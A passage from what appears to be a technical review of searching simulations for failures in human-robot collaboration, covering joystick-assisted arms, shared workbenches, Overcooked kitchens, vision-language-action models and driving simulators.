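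The problem occurs when a person slows down next to an object for some other reason. For illustration, let $\alpha$ be 0.1, $\delta$ be 5 centimetres, and the hand's full speed be 10 centimetres per second, or 0.2 centimetres per step at 50 steps a second. The bottles are 8 centimetres apart in a column. The hand is at the near one, and the person pushes towards the far one at 4 centimetres per second, 40% of full speed.

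If the person wants the far bottle, a step at full speed would add a cost of 0.1 and reduce future cost by 0.1, leaving the total unchanged. The weaker push reduces future cost by only 0.04, so the total rises by 0.06. If the person wants the near bottle, the same push moves the hand less than a millimetre away from it, where the cost is still almost zero. The second row of the table shows the same calculation with a cost that stays at 0.1 until the hand reaches the object.

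| Cost near an object | Waste if the person wants the near bottle | Waste if the person wants the far bottle | The push counts as evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero | 0.002 | 0.06 | the near bottle |
| Stays constant | 0.14 | 0.06 | the far bottle |

With the falling cost, the odds in favour of the near bottle grow about 18-fold every second, even though the person is pushing away from it the whole time. With the constant cost, a second of the same pushing multiplies the odds in favour of the far bottle by about 55. In this example, the original controller treats a push as evidence for the far bottle only if the push exceeds about 95% of full speed.

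Erratic steering can cause the same failure. Once a few bad waypoints have brought the hand close to the wrong bottle, the falling cost makes the controller keep treating that bottle as the goal. A column of bottles has the same effect without any bad steering, because the hand passes the near bottle on its way to the far one.

### Two motions that cancel

A wrong belief would do little harm if the person could simply steer away. The robot's cost function, as Javdani and colleagues first described it, includes a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the robot's motion $a$ and the person's command $u$. If the remaining cost rises by $k$ for each unit of motion in some direction, the controller minimises

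$$k a + (a-u)^2,$$

and the minimum is at $a = u - k/2$. The arm therefore carries out the person's command plus a motion of its own towards the objects it considers likely, and the two can point in opposite directions.

The simulated human pushes in proportion to the distance from the next waypoint. Suppose, for illustration, that each centimetre of distance adds 2 centimetres per second to the push, and that the robot's own motion is 4 centimetres per second back towards the near bottle.

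| Distance to the next waypoint | Person's command | Robot's own motion | Resulting motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 6 cm/s forward | 4 cm/s back | 2 cm/s forward |
| 2 cm | 4 cm/s forward | 4 cm/s back | none |
| 1 cm | 2 cm/s forward | 4 cm/s back | 2 cm/s back |

When the hand is 3 centimetres from the waypoint, it moves to 2 centimetres away and stops. If something nudges it closer, the push weakens and the hand slides back. The simulated human never reaches the waypoint, so it never moves on to the next one, and the same push continues until the 10 seconds are over.

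### Two checks and what they leave open

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested each cause separately. When they removed the falling part of the cost, the arm reached the right bottle in both the erratic and column examples. When they kept the cost unchanged and had the user push as hard as possible towards the right bottle, the arm came free. In the illustration above, a full push of 10 centimetres per second would leave 6 centimetres per second of forward motion.

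The first check is good evidence that the falling cost was necessary for these two failures, since nothing else changed. It also shows that the near bottle was not simply in the way in the simulation. However, the check covers only two scenarios from an archive with many timeouts, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis do not report a new search with the altered controller. Such a search would have shown how many of the other timeouts had the same cause, and whether a constant cost creates new failures, for example by giving the person less help lining up the grasp.

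They suggest keeping the falling cost but making the distance at which it begins proportional to the gap between the objects. This would shrink the region in which the controller becomes confident too quickly, though a hand that has already stopped right at the wrong bottle would still be inside it. They also propose penalising motions that would make the controller very confident about one object, or allowing for the possibility that the person changes their mind. Allowing for a change of mind would keep the controller from becoming almost certain. If the odds favour the wrong bottle by a million to one, evidence for the right one has to halve them 20 times to bring them back to even, but from 99 to one, about seven halvings are enough. They reported no tests of these proposals. Nikolaidis later wrote that the team had used the failures to refine the cost function and prevent the arm from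 failing.

The second check shows how much the failure depends on the simulated human, which does not react when the arm stops. Few people would watch a stationary arm for several seconds without pushing harder, and users in Fontaine and Nikolaidis's pilot studies did push harder when the arm needed correcting. They conclude that a real user would always reach the bottle eventually but might have to "fight" the robot. The timeout is therefore best read as a sign of wasted effort and delay.

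The label "nearly perfect" may also be misleading. When one bottle is closely behind another, the simulated human's straight path may run through the nearer one, while a real person would probably steer around it. The sideways commands in that detour might help the controller tell the bottles apart.

Still, the controller's overconfidence comes from its own cost function. Javdani and colleagues assume a user who steers towards the goal without accounting for the robot's help, and the simulated human behaves this way. We can fairly attribute the wrong choice of bottle to the controller and the failure to correct it to the simulated human.

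### Two safe motions that add up to a collision

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also used the search to compare hindsight optimisation with linear policy blending, a common and simpler way of sharing control. Linear blending takes a weighted average of the two motions,

$$\text{motion} = w \times \text{robot's motion} + (1-w) \times \text{person's command},$$

where the weight $w$ depends on how confident the robot is about the goal. In the version they tested, $w$ rises from 0 to at most 0.6.

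An average can be worse than either of the things averaged. Suppose there is an obstacle 10 centimetres ahead that reaches 5 centimetres to each side. The person steers around it to the left, at 5 centimetres per second forward and 5 to the left. The robot's plan goes around it to the right at the same speeds. Each would be 10 centimetres clear of the centre by the time the hand draws level with the obstacle. With a weight of 0.6, the sideways motion is

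$$0.6 \times 5 - 0.4 \times 5 = 1 \text{ centimetre per second to the right},$$

so the hand is only 2 centimetres off centre after two seconds and runs into the obstacle.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) had already predicted this kind of problem in theory. It proved that linear blending is, in general, suboptimal when the goal is to combine agreement with the operator, safety and efficiency. It also showed that linear blending follows from a more general probabilistic model only if the operator and the robot each have a single most likely course of action, which isn't the case when there are two good ways around an obstacle.

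For the comparison, Fontaine and Nikolaidis placed an obstacle between the arm and a single goal object, so the controller could not pick the wrong goal. The ideal path now led around the obstacle. The search varied the left-right positions of the obstacle and the goal object, along with the five sideways shifts in the person's path. The archive had three axes: the left-right distance between the two objects, human variation, and whether the hand hit the obstacle. They ran MAP-Elites once for each controller, with 20,000 scenarios of up to 15 seconds each.

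| | Linear blending | Hindsight optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of archive cells filled | 69% | 47% |
| Cells with a collision | many | very few |
| Average time in the cells without a collision | 7.95 s | 6.70 s |

Coverage usually measures how well a search did, but here high coverage is evidence of a poor controller, because half of the cells can only be filled by collisions. Linear blending filled 69% of the cells, so at least 19% of all cells, or 38% of the collision half, must contain collisions. Some of these collisions happened with a nearly perfect user, when the person and the robot had chosen opposite sides of the obstacle. When the two objects were far enough apart sideways for an almost straight path to the goal, only very erratic steering caused a collision.

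Hindsight optimisation looks much safer, but the comparison gave it an advantage. With only one possible goal, there is no uncertainty about the goal, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis treat the method as identical to blending in which the robot takes over completely. They say it had no collisions because the robot's policy alone determined the motion. The comparison is therefore between an arm that gives the person 40% of the control and one that gives them none, so the second could be expected to keep to its own safe path. In the bottle experiment, the arm added the person's command to its own motion, and a controller that does this could run into the same problem as linear blending.

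People may also dislike the safer option. Fontaine and Nikolaidis note that users preferred blending in simple tasks. The difference in time agrees with earlier user studies, although the two averages come from different sets of cells.

The few collisions under hindsight optimisation were artefacts. The simulator occasionally sent velocity commands to the arm late, and the hand drifted into the obstacle. A search that gives unusual outcomes their own cells tends to collect such glitches, so replaying the stored cases was necessary here too.

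### The same failures on a real arm

Fontaine and Nikolaidis repeated some of the scenarios on a real robot arm, with a person working the joystick, to show that the failures could occur in deployed systems. This is evidence that the arm didn't get stuck only because of the simulator's physics or lag.

Repeating the failures is weaker evidence about how users would behave, because someone who sets out to repeat a failure can steer in the way that produces it. The researchers also don't report the number of attempts, the number of operators or the success rate. They propose a better test, in which study participants would use the arm with the objects placed as in the failure scenarios, to see whether the participants act in ways that cause the same failures.

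### What the axes left out

Neither axis of the original archives measured whether the bottles stood in a column. The distance between the bottles is a poor substitute, because the joystick gives a direction, and the direction from the hand to each bottle also depends on how the bottles are arranged. From a hand 40 centimetres away, the directions to two bottles 8 centimetres apart differ by about 11 degrees if the bottles stand side by side and by 0 degrees if they stand in a column.

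The archive still exposed the failure because each cell keeps its slowest run. Suppose that with nearly perfect steering the arm takes 5 seconds when the bottles are side by side and times out when they are in a column. Both runs belong in the same cell, so the timeout replaces the quick run. This helps find the failure but makes it harder to understand. Someone looking only at the grid would see that near-perfect users fail at a distance of 8 centimetres and might conclude that they always do, because the quick run is gone. A person had to watch the replay to notice that the bottles were in a column.

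The obstacle experiment shows how a well-chosen axis can help explain a failure. One axis was the left-right distance between the goal and the obstacle, which is zero when the goal is exactly behind the obstacle. Hindsight optimisation sometimes timed out in that position, as the arm wavered between reaching for the goal and backing away from the obstacle. These timeouts form visible bars in the archive, so the problem could be located from the grid, unlike in the bottle experiment, where the failure had a different cause.

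Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend searching in rounds. A tester searches with an initial set of measures, turns whatever the failures have in common into a new measure, and searches again. For the arm, they suggest measuring how closely the objects line up in a column. One possible measure is the angle between the directions to the two bottles.

However, each extra axis makes the archive much larger. Dividing the angle into 20 intervals would increase the 2,500 cells for distance and variation to 50,000, five times the number of scenarios in one of the original runs. It may be better to replace an old axis than to add a new one. Another option, which Nikolaidis describes from the later search, is to use the highest probability that the robot assigned to any wrong goal. This separates failures in which the robot inferred the wrong goal from those in which it inferred the right one and still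 got stuck. But the tester then needs access to the controller's beliefs, so the test is no longer fully black-box.

### Letting a network choose the measures

A tester might also leave the choice of measures to a neural network. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) is a version of MAP-Elites that learns its own grid. It records raw data from each run, such as an image or a list of joint angles. A network called an autoencoder learns to compress these data into a few numbers and reconstruct the original from them. The network also learns a fixed number of reference points, each of which defines a cell of the archive, and a new run goes into the cell of the nearest point. Every five rounds, the method retrains the network on the data collected so far and sorts the stored runs into the updated cells.

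They compared the learned grid with MAP-Elites using a hand-designed grid. In one task, a wheeled robot had to reach as many different places as possible. In an empty room, both methods covered nearly everything, and MAP-Elites had the better QD-score. In an L-shaped space, the learned grid did clearly better on both coverage and QD-score. In another task, a robot arm with seven joints had to reach one fixed point in as many different poses as possible. Both methods had the same coverage when all joints moved freely, but the learned grid covered more when some joints were restricted.

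So a learned grid helps most when the tester does not know in advance which outcomes are possible. The hand-designed grid for the L-shaped space ignored the walls, and the one for the restricted arm ignored the arm's limits. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis say that MAP-Elites would need information about the restrictions to compete. A tester who knew the restrictions could supply that information.

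The method also still depends on domain knowledge. Someone chose to record an image of the wheeled robot's final position, which was the property that was supposed to vary. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis acknowledge that a poor choice of data or network can slow the method or worsen its results. They also measured coverage on a hand-designed grid, because they needed a common standard to compare the methods.

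They did not use the method to search for failures, so we don't know whether it would have separated the column of bottles from the other arrangements. An autoencoder keeps whatever it needs to reconstruct its data, which may not be what makes a controller fail. Given only the bottles' coordinates, it might put a column and a slightly staggered pair in the same cell, although the arm gets stuck in only one of the two cases. Recordings of the hand's path would probably work better, since a hand that stops halfway leaves a very different path from one that arrives. But the learned cells have no names such as "distance" or "alignment", so an engineer would still have to replay the runs in a cell to find out what they have in common.

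## A person and a robot at one workbench: predicting outcomes to search faster

The joystick searches could run 10,000 simulations because each lasted 10 seconds at most. Many jobs that a person and a robot share take much longer. Bhatt and colleagues tested a robot arm in a packaging task where one simulation takes a couple of minutes, so running 10,000 in a row would take about two weeks. They trained a neural network to predict how a run would end, and ran the simulator only on scenarios that looked promising.

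In the task, three boxes stand on an L-shaped table. The person sticks a label on each box and the robot stamps each box, but they can't work on the same box at the same time. Each label is for a specific box, so the person is committed to that box after picking up its label. The robot uses the same stamp on every box, so it can switch boxes on the way.

Like the joystick arm's controller, this controller uses hindsight optimisation, but it infers the person's goal from their hand movement and tries to move the arm to a different box. For each box the person might be reaching for, it picks the nearest other box that still needs a stamp. The arm moves in an average of the directions to the picked boxes, each weighted by the estimated probability that the person is reaching for the corresponding box.

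A scenario consists of six numbers, the coordinates of the three boxes, and its score is the time the team needs, up to a limit of 100 seconds. In the main experiments, the search does not vary the behavior of the simulated human, who takes a nearly shortest path to each box and ignores the robot.

### An inner loop of predictions and an outer loop of simulations

The surrogate model first uses the six coordinates to predict two maps of the table, which show where the person and the robot will spend their time. It then uses the maps and the coordinates to predict the completion time and the diversity measures. Nikolaidis reports that predicting such maps was essential for good performance in earlier work on games.

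The search alternates between two loops:

1. In the inner loop, a quality diversity search fills a temporary archive using only the network's predictions.
2. In the outer loop, the program takes a selection of scenarios from that archive and simulates them. It stores them in the real archive according to their true times and measures.
3. The program adds these results to the training data, retrains the network, and starts the inner loop again with an empty temporary archive.

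The network might predict 95 seconds for a layout that takes only 40 in simulation. The inner search favours such overestimates because they look like severe failures. Simulating the layout then provides the example needed to correct the network. The final archive contains only simulated results, so a wrong prediction can waste a simulation but can't add a false failure.

The predictions were not very precise. Predicted completion times for the workbench were off by 3 to 3.5 seconds on average, and only 2% to 4% of the scenarios landed in the predicted archive cell. In one of the two workbench archives, each cell is 1 centimetre wide on one axis and 0.01 wide on the other, which is a probability, so the average errors of 2 centimetres and 0.09 add up to 11 cells. Bhatt and colleagues generously describe this as "only a few cells away". However, the method needs scenarios that turn out to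 differ from one another, and these scenarios did differ, even though most missed their predicted cells.

### Repairing impossible layouts

The search may propose boxes that overlap or hang in the air beside the table. Before each simulation, a repair program moves the boxes to the closest valid layout. If the search proposes positions $(x_i', y_i')$, the program finds the positions $(x_i, y_i)$ that minimise

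$$\sum_i (x_i - x_i')^2 + (y_i - y_i')^2,$$

provided that every box lies in an area that both the person and the robot can reach, and no two boxes overlap. This is a mixed-integer program, because it combines continuous coordinates with yes-or-no choices, such as which part of the table a box belongs to.

After repair, a box that was 3 centimetres beyond the table's edge can end up at the same spot on the edge as one that was 30 centimetres beyond it, so the search can drift further off the table without changing the repaired scenario. Bhatt and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the repair from the score. When they left this penalty out, none of the runs with a surrogate model finished, because the search moved towards extreme coordinates where the network's errors were large enough to cause numerical failures.

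### What gradients add

Bhatt and colleagues tested two versions of the inner search. One uses CMA-MAE, which keeps a slowly rising threshold for each cell. The other uses CMA-MAEGA, which adds gradients. A simulator returns only the outcome of a run, but a neural network also allows the program to calculate how each prediction would change if a box moved slightly. If $\theta$ is the current layout, $f$ the predicted time, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the predicted measures, each new layout is

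$$\theta' = \theta + c_0 \nabla f + c_1 \nabla m_1 + c_2 \nabla m_2.$$

A positive $c_0$ moves the boxes so that the predicted time rises, and a negative $c_2$ lowers the second measure. The algorithm adjusts only the three coefficients, even if a scenario has hundreds of coordinates, and adapts them towards values that improve the archive.

The gradients helped less than Bhatt and colleagues expected. The version that used them did better on the joystick task, where nine numbers define a scenario. At the workbench, where six numbers define one, it did worse with one set of measures and showed no significant difference with the other. Bhatt and colleagues suspect gradients help mainly when there are more numbers to search.

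### Two ways to describe the same task

They ran the workbench search with two pairs of diversity measures. One pair is the smallest distance between any two boxes and the highest probability the robot ever gave to a box the person did not want. The other is the length of the robot's path and the total time the person or the robot spent waiting for a box to become free.

Wrong-goal belief follows up on the joystick experiment, in which the arm stopped at the wrong bottle. Because wrong-goal belief is an axis of the archive, the search also looks for slow runs in which the robot correctly inferred the person's goal.

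Such runs exist, and a wrong belief doesn't always slow the team down. The examples that Bhatt and colleagues describe include the following. The first two come from an additional search for quick runs:

| What happened | Highest belief in a wrong box | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes close together, so the robot could quickly switch | 0.8 | 31 s |
| Boxes far apart, so the robot could easily tell them apart | 0.4 | 38 s |
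| Robot expected the person at a box near their path and slowed down | 0.9 | 77 s |
| Robot read the person correctly but came close to its joint limits | 0.3 | long delay, no time given |

The lowest this measure can go is about 0.3, because the three boxes are equally likely at the start. These are a few selected runs, but they suggest that wrong-goal belief would be a poor guide for the search. A search that maximised it might have converged on layouts like the first one, where the team finished in 31 seconds. It works better as a diversity measure, because the archive keeps slow runs at every level of belief.

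Path length and waiting time describe how time was spent, not what may have caused a delay. They overlap with the score, since a longer path or wait usually makes the whole task longer. But they can distinguish between delays that wrong-goal belief may not. In one scenario from this archive, the person worked on box 1 and then box 2 while the robot worked on box 2 and then box 1. They worked without conflict until both needed box 3. Better guesses about the person's next box would not have prevented that conflict, because the robot would have had to plan the order of its work.

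### Changing the measures changed the ranking

The table shows the average QD-score of each method after 10,000 simulations:

| Method | Workbench: spacing and wrong-goal belief | Workbench: path length and waiting | Joystick task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model with gradients | 106,875 | 19,262 | 21,400 |
| Surrogate model without gradients | 112,962 | 18,734 | 21,043 |
| CMA-MAE | 87,400 | 15,612 | 17,972 |
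| MAP-Elites | 67,731 | 18,435 | 11,758 |
| Random search | 62,377 | 13,856 | 9,647 |

Both surrogate methods clearly beat all the others on the joystick task and on the workbench with spacing and wrong-goal belief. On the workbench with path length and waiting, they beat CMA-MAE and random search but did not differ significantly from MAP-Elites. Each surrogate method had only five runs, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage.

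Bhatt and colleagues attribute the result to how easily the robot's path can be varied. MAP-Elites works by making small changes to scenarios. If all three boxes are in the same part of the table, small changes to their positions produce different path lengths. Long waits are harder to preserve because a small change may let the robot guess the person's box and go elsewhere. MAP-Elites filled more of the region with short paths and short waits, while the surrogate methods found more and slower scenarios in the rest of the archive. The totals are similar, but an engineer who wants to know why people have to wait would learn more from the surrogate archives.

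The two workbench columns come from the same task, robot and number of simulations, and differ only in the measures. CMA-MAE scored 29% higher than MAP-Elites with one pair of measures and 15% lower with the other, so one search algorithm may be better than another only for the measures tested. As with the joystick grids, the scores don't show which pair of measures is better, and here one archive has 1,755 cells and the other 1,000.

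The surrogate's advantage also shrank in an additional experiment with spacing and wrong-goal belief, where the search could change how fast and how rationally the simulated human moved. CMA-MAE alone scored 120,687, practically the same as the surrogate method without gradients (120,790) and more than the version with gradients. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the outcome is harder to predict because a small change in the person alters the whole run. This is a limitation for testing robots around people, whose behaviour is often what testers most want to vary. Varying the human's behaviour didn't reveal new kinds of failure either, perhaps because the researchers had ruled out very slow or irrational people.

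### When predictions save time

Fewer simulations don't always mean a shorter search, because training the network and running the inner loop also take time. Suppose a surrogate method needs a share $r$ of the simulations that another method needs for the same score. If each simulation takes time $T$ and the surrogate adds an overhead $h$ per simulation, the surrogate is faster when

$$r(T + h) < T.$$

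If predicting outcomes halves the number of simulations needed, it saves time only when the overhead per simulation is shorter than the simulation itself. An overhead of 30 seconds would be worthwhile for a two-minute simulation but not for a five-second one.

On the workbench task, the surrogate methods reached high scores in less real time than the others. On the joystick task, they needed fewer simulations but more hours to match the simpler methods. If running time matters, Bhatt and colleagues recommend surrogate models only where simulations are slow. Even on the workbench task, a complete run took 12 to 24 hours on machines that ran many simulations in parallel.

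### Two failures on a real arm

Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of the scenarios with a real arm and a depth camera that tracked the person's hand. One came from the archive for path length and waiting. The person has just labelled box 1 and the robot has stamped box 3. The robot still has to stamp boxes 1 and 2, and box 2 is nearer. Suppose its beliefs about the person's next box are as follows:

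| Box the person may want | Probability (illustrative) | Box the robot would then choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 |
| 3 | 30% | 2 |

Box 2 gets a weight of 60%, so the robot moves mainly towards the box that the person most probably wants. When it becomes clear that the person is going there, the robot has to travel back to box 1. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the delay to slow inference, but the rule for choosing a box also contributes to it. The controller still counts box 1 as a possible destination for the person, although the person has already labelled it. Without that option, the probability of box 2 in this example would rise to 57%, and the robot would head for box 1 straight away.

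The other scenario is the run in the earlier table where the belief in a wrong box never exceeded 0.3. As the arm moves in a straight line between two parts of the workbench, it nearly hits itself or reaches a joint limit. It has to stop and plan a new path, which causes a long delay. An engineer would have to improve the arm's path planning or move the boxes, since better inference would not help.

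In these recreations, the user copied the simulated human's motions. The recreations show that the arm fails in these ways if someone moves that way, and Bhatt and colleagues claim no more than this. They did not let people use the system freely because they expected the failures to be so rare that a study would need a very large number of participants.

The search also found failures that existed only in the simulator. The real arm could reach some box positions that the simulated arm could not, because the file describing the robot's shape and joints contained small errors. Bhatt and colleagues corrected the file. A search for slow runs is good at finding such mistakes because a box the arm can never reach produces the worst possible score.

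### Team fluency in a shared kitchen

Waiting time and path length each measure one kind of delay. Researchers can also measure fluency, which is how well the team's movements fit together. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, used two fluency measures in a version of the video game Overcooked, where a person and a robot cook and deliver two soups. Concurrent motion is the percentage of total time during which both are active. Time stuck is the number of steps at which neither changes position or direction.

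The search varied the kitchen. A neural network trained on human-designed kitchens generated new ones, and a repair program ensured that both cooks could reach everything they needed. CMA-ME, a forerunner of CMA-MAE, then searched for the best-performing kitchen at each combination of the two measures. The kitchens with low fluency had long corridors where one cook had to wait for the other. In one of them, the simulated human walked towards the onions without accounting for the robot, while the robot planned on the false assumption that the human would give way.

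A separate search in the same study looked for failures. Fontaine and colleagues simulated each kitchen with a robot that had to infer what the person was doing and again with one that was given this information, then searched for kitchens that maximised the difference in performance. A kitchen that is slow only because the onions are far from the pot scores low, since both robots lose time there. This score directs the search towards failures caused by wrong inference, without anyone having to define an inference failure. In one example, the two cooks got stuck in a corridor, and the simulator made random moves to free them. The robot treated the human's random step towards the onions as a sign of intent and blocked the way to the dishes.

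This study also tested whether its measures depend on the simulated human. When the human made a random move 5% of the time, the kitchens kept much of their original order, with a rank correlation of 0.85 for time stuck and 0.77 for concurrent motion, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. Then 27 people played online with the same robot. Concurrent motion was significantly higher in the kitchens that the simulation had rated as fluent. Time stuck didn't differ, even though it had held up better against random moves, because people quickly gave way to the robot. Random moves are therefore a poor substitute for the ways people differ from a simulated human, such as stepping aside.

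### Newer tests of robots that work with people

Researchers have also searched over what the person does. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) searches possible worker behaviours for those that create hazards, since simulating only expected behaviour can miss critical hazards. Many behaviours that such a search could try make little sense in a given workplace, so *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses a model trained on images and text to propose behaviour that fits the surroundings, such as lifting and sorting packages in a warehouse. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) uses difficult partners from a generative model to train, rather than test, an AI cook in Overcooked.

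The newest robot controllers are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them and an older type of controller with simulated people in 13 tasks. The best success rates were 53% when the person gave instructions through gestures or demonstrations, 50% when the person and robot worked together, and 10% when the person interfered with the robot's work. In the joint tasks, the robot often attempted the right action too early or too late, again showing that a robot can understand the task and still fail the person. *HABIT* (2026) likewise found that robots in closely linked tasks often started the next step before the person had finished theirs.

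*HRIBench* also shows how an interaction metric can mislead. In the tasks with interference, all three controllers scored perfectly for doing things in the right order, although they failed 90% of the time. But *HRIBench* tests every controller on the same fixed scenarios rather than adapting them to each controller's weaknesses, as a search would.

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) run an adaptive search on vision-language-action models, with repair and CMA-MAE's rising thresholds but without a human partner. The search varies 25 numbers that describe object positions, the camera, lighting and colours. To measure diversity, the program records the activity in one of the tested model's last layers at the start of a run and compresses it to two numbers, so nobody has to decide in advance whether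 spacing or lighting matters.

The search keeps only environments in which the robot succeeds at least once in four attempts, because the successful runs later serve as training data. After training on these runs, one model's success rate in new environments from the same kind of search rose from 38% to 82%. The filter makes sense for training, but in testing it can hide serious weaknesses. If the robot's true success rate in an environment is 25%, it has a 32% chance ($0.75^4$) of failing all four attempts, and the search then discards that environment.

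Zhao and colleagues found more varied environments than either random changes or an optimiser that only maximised failures. They checked this with an image-recognition network separate from the network whose activity guided the search. However, this check measures how different the scenes look, not how many different mistakes the robot makes. They also didn't run the same search with hand-chosen measures, so it is unknown whether the guiding network's activity is a better guide to failures than something as simple as the distance between two objects.

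## Whether the failures would happen outside the simulation

A failure in a simulator may come from the simulator's physics or graphics, or from a simulated person who behaves in a way no real person would. Even a failure that could happen on a real road may be too rare to matter. Researchers have reproduced a few of the robot arms' failures on real arms, but they have seen most of the driving failures only in the simulator that produced them.

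### Running the same road in several simulators

A tester can at least check whether a failure also occurs in a different simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives the example of a 70-metre road with three bends, where the same driving software kept the car in its lane in one simulator but not in two others.

The MultiSim method runs every road in two simulators during the search. Each road is defined by the angles and lengths of its five segments. A genetic algorithm looks for roads on which the car strays far from the centre of its lane in both simulators. It also favours roads on which the simulators give similar results, and roads unlike those it has already stored. For example, a road with deviations of 2.6 and 2.5 metres scores better on agreement than one with deviations of 3.0 and 0.4 metres. After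 the search, a road counts as a failure only if the car strays more than 2.2 metres in both simulators, so only the first of these would count.

MultiSim searched for failures in three lane-keeping systems. DAVE-2 is a fairly simple neural network that steers from camera images, ViT uses the newer transformer design, and TCP combines the images with a planned path. Of the three simulators, BeamNG models how a car's body deforms, while Udacity and Donkey treat it as rigid. MultiSim searched with two of them and repeated each failure five times in the third, counting it as valid if it recurred every time.

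On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures passed this check. When the search used a single simulator, only 47% of its failures occurred in the other two as well. Not all of the remaining 53% are disagreements between simulators, because the same simulator can give different results when it repeats a run.

The comparison favours MultiSim, because failures from a single simulator had to recur in all ten repeats, while MultiSim's had to recur in only five. A failure that happens 90% of the time in every simulator would recur in all five repeats with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, but in all ten with probability 35%. MultiSim's failures had also already occurred in two simulators before the check began. A fairer baseline is an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then reruns each one's roads in the other. It reached 65%, so most of the gain in reliability comes from requiring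 failures to occur in two simulators, whether this is checked during the search or afterwards. Checking it during the search did produce up to 3.4 times as many valid failures in the same time.

The best pair of simulators depended on the driving software. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures for DAVE-2 and 98% of those for ViT were valid, but only about a quarter of those for TCP were. For TCP, the best pair was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% valid. The failures found with BeamNG and Donkey were checked in Udacity, which may partly explain the very high figures. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car steers less sharply in Udacity, so it may leave its lane more easily there, causing too many failures to be counted as valid.

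They also trained a classifier to predict disagreement, so that the search could skip such roads without simulating them. This roughly doubled the number of valid failures per run for TCP, from 4.1 to 8.3, but made little difference for DAVE-2 (23.0 to 25.3) and ViT (15.5 to 15.8). In the example they show, the predicted disagreements lie between the roads the car handles and those it fails on. This is plausible because a small difference in physics can change the outcome of a borderline case. A search for agreement may therefore neglect roads near the limit of what the software can handle.

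Some disagreements looked like simulator quirks. In BeamNG, the car often moved into the left lane shortly before the road ended, perhaps because of how the end of the road looked to the camera. Discarding such failures is sensible, but the method would also discard a real failure that only the simulator with the best physics can reproduce, and it would keep a false one if all the simulators share the same error. The study shows that a failure doesn't depend on one simulator, but it included no real car, so it doesn't show that the failure would happen on a road.

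### Simulated people and real ones

A second simulator doesn't help if it contains the same unrealistic pedestrian. The studies so far used very simple people and drivers:

| Test | How the simulated person or driver behaves | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Car at a crosswalk | Walks straight ahead unless the search changes their speed or direction | Noticing the car |
| Highway search with human danger labels | Makes whichever of five manoeuvres the search picks | A preference for ordinary driving |
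| Highway search by Humeniuk and colleagues | Picks one of five manoeuvres after training to cause valid collisions | Anything in between, such as drifting slowly out of a lane |
| Joystick-controlled arm | Steers towards five waypoints, which may lie off the direct line | Pushing harder when the arm stops |
| Shared workbench | Takes a nearly shortest path to each box | Reacting to the robot |

The drivers may be more hostile than real ones, while the joystick user and the worker at least want the task to succeed.

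In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) looked for human behaviour that makes a robot fail but still looks natural. In their simulation, a robot arm scratches an itch for a seated person. Only the person knows whether the itch is on the forearm or the upper arm. The robot earns reward for scratching the right spot and loses reward for touching the body anywhere else. The researchers first trained a simulated person and a robot together. They then kept the person's behaviour fixed and trained a new robot to help that person, which it did successfully nearly every time.

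Next, they trained other simulated people to make this robot fail. Each of them tries to maximise

$$-R - \lambda D,$$

where $R$ is the robot's reward and $D$ measures how much the person's movements differ from the original person's. To estimate $D$, a neural network called a discriminator learns to tell the two apart. It needed 40 recordings of the original person, about ten minutes in total.

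The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for unnatural movement. Suppose flailing gives $-R = 0.9$ and $D = 0.8$, while reaching a little too far gives $-R = 0.6$ and $D = 0.2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, flailing scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.58. With $\lambda = 1$, reaching too far scores higher, at 0.40 to 0.10. He and colleagues trained 54 simulated people with different values of $\lambda$ for each robot and plotted how harmful and how natural each one was. The outermost points form what they call the natural-adversarial frontier. A smaller area under the frontier means a natural-looking person can cause less harm.

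Many failures came from people in the middle of the range, whose movements the discriminator classified as the original person's 40% to 80% of the time. Training the robot further on some of these failures reduced the area from 0.630 to 0.473, and the robot still succeeded every time with the original person. Two existing methods for making robots more robust did worse. One reduced the area to 0.584, but the success rate fell to 83%. The other had an area of 0.668, worse than that of the robot with no special training, although the study's text describes both methods as improvements.

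He and colleagues then compared the frontiers of two robots with how real people behaved in virtual reality. Eight newcomers used the robots normally, and one of the researchers tried to make them fail. At the same level of naturalness, the search found more harmful behaviour than either the newcomers or the researcher produced. The researcher felt that the robot with the larger area was easier to break, because just stretching out an arm sent it into an unstable spin. He and colleagues conclude that the frontier predicts how well a robot will work in use, but two robots and one person's impression are weak evidence.

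The bigger weakness is that "natural" here means similar to the original simulated person, who was not trained on human recordings. Fifteen people compared the movements found by the search with those of real users and on the whole saw little difference in naturalness, but they were asked which movement looked more like the simulated person's, not which looked more human. The newcomers in virtual reality had also watched that simulated person first and been told to move similarly in their own way. Someone with a tremor or a stiff shoulder might move quite differently, and those movements might count as unnatural.

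The discriminator also evaluates each moment separately, so it could accept a series of normal postures in an order no person would follow. He and colleagues suggest training it on recordings of real people and having it evaluate whole sequences.

Even perfect recordings of normal use would not include every way people treat robots. *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019) cites earlier studies in which people, especially children, were hostile or even abusive towards robots. Whether a tester should count failures caused by such behaviour depends on where the robot will work.

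### Estimating how often a failure would happen

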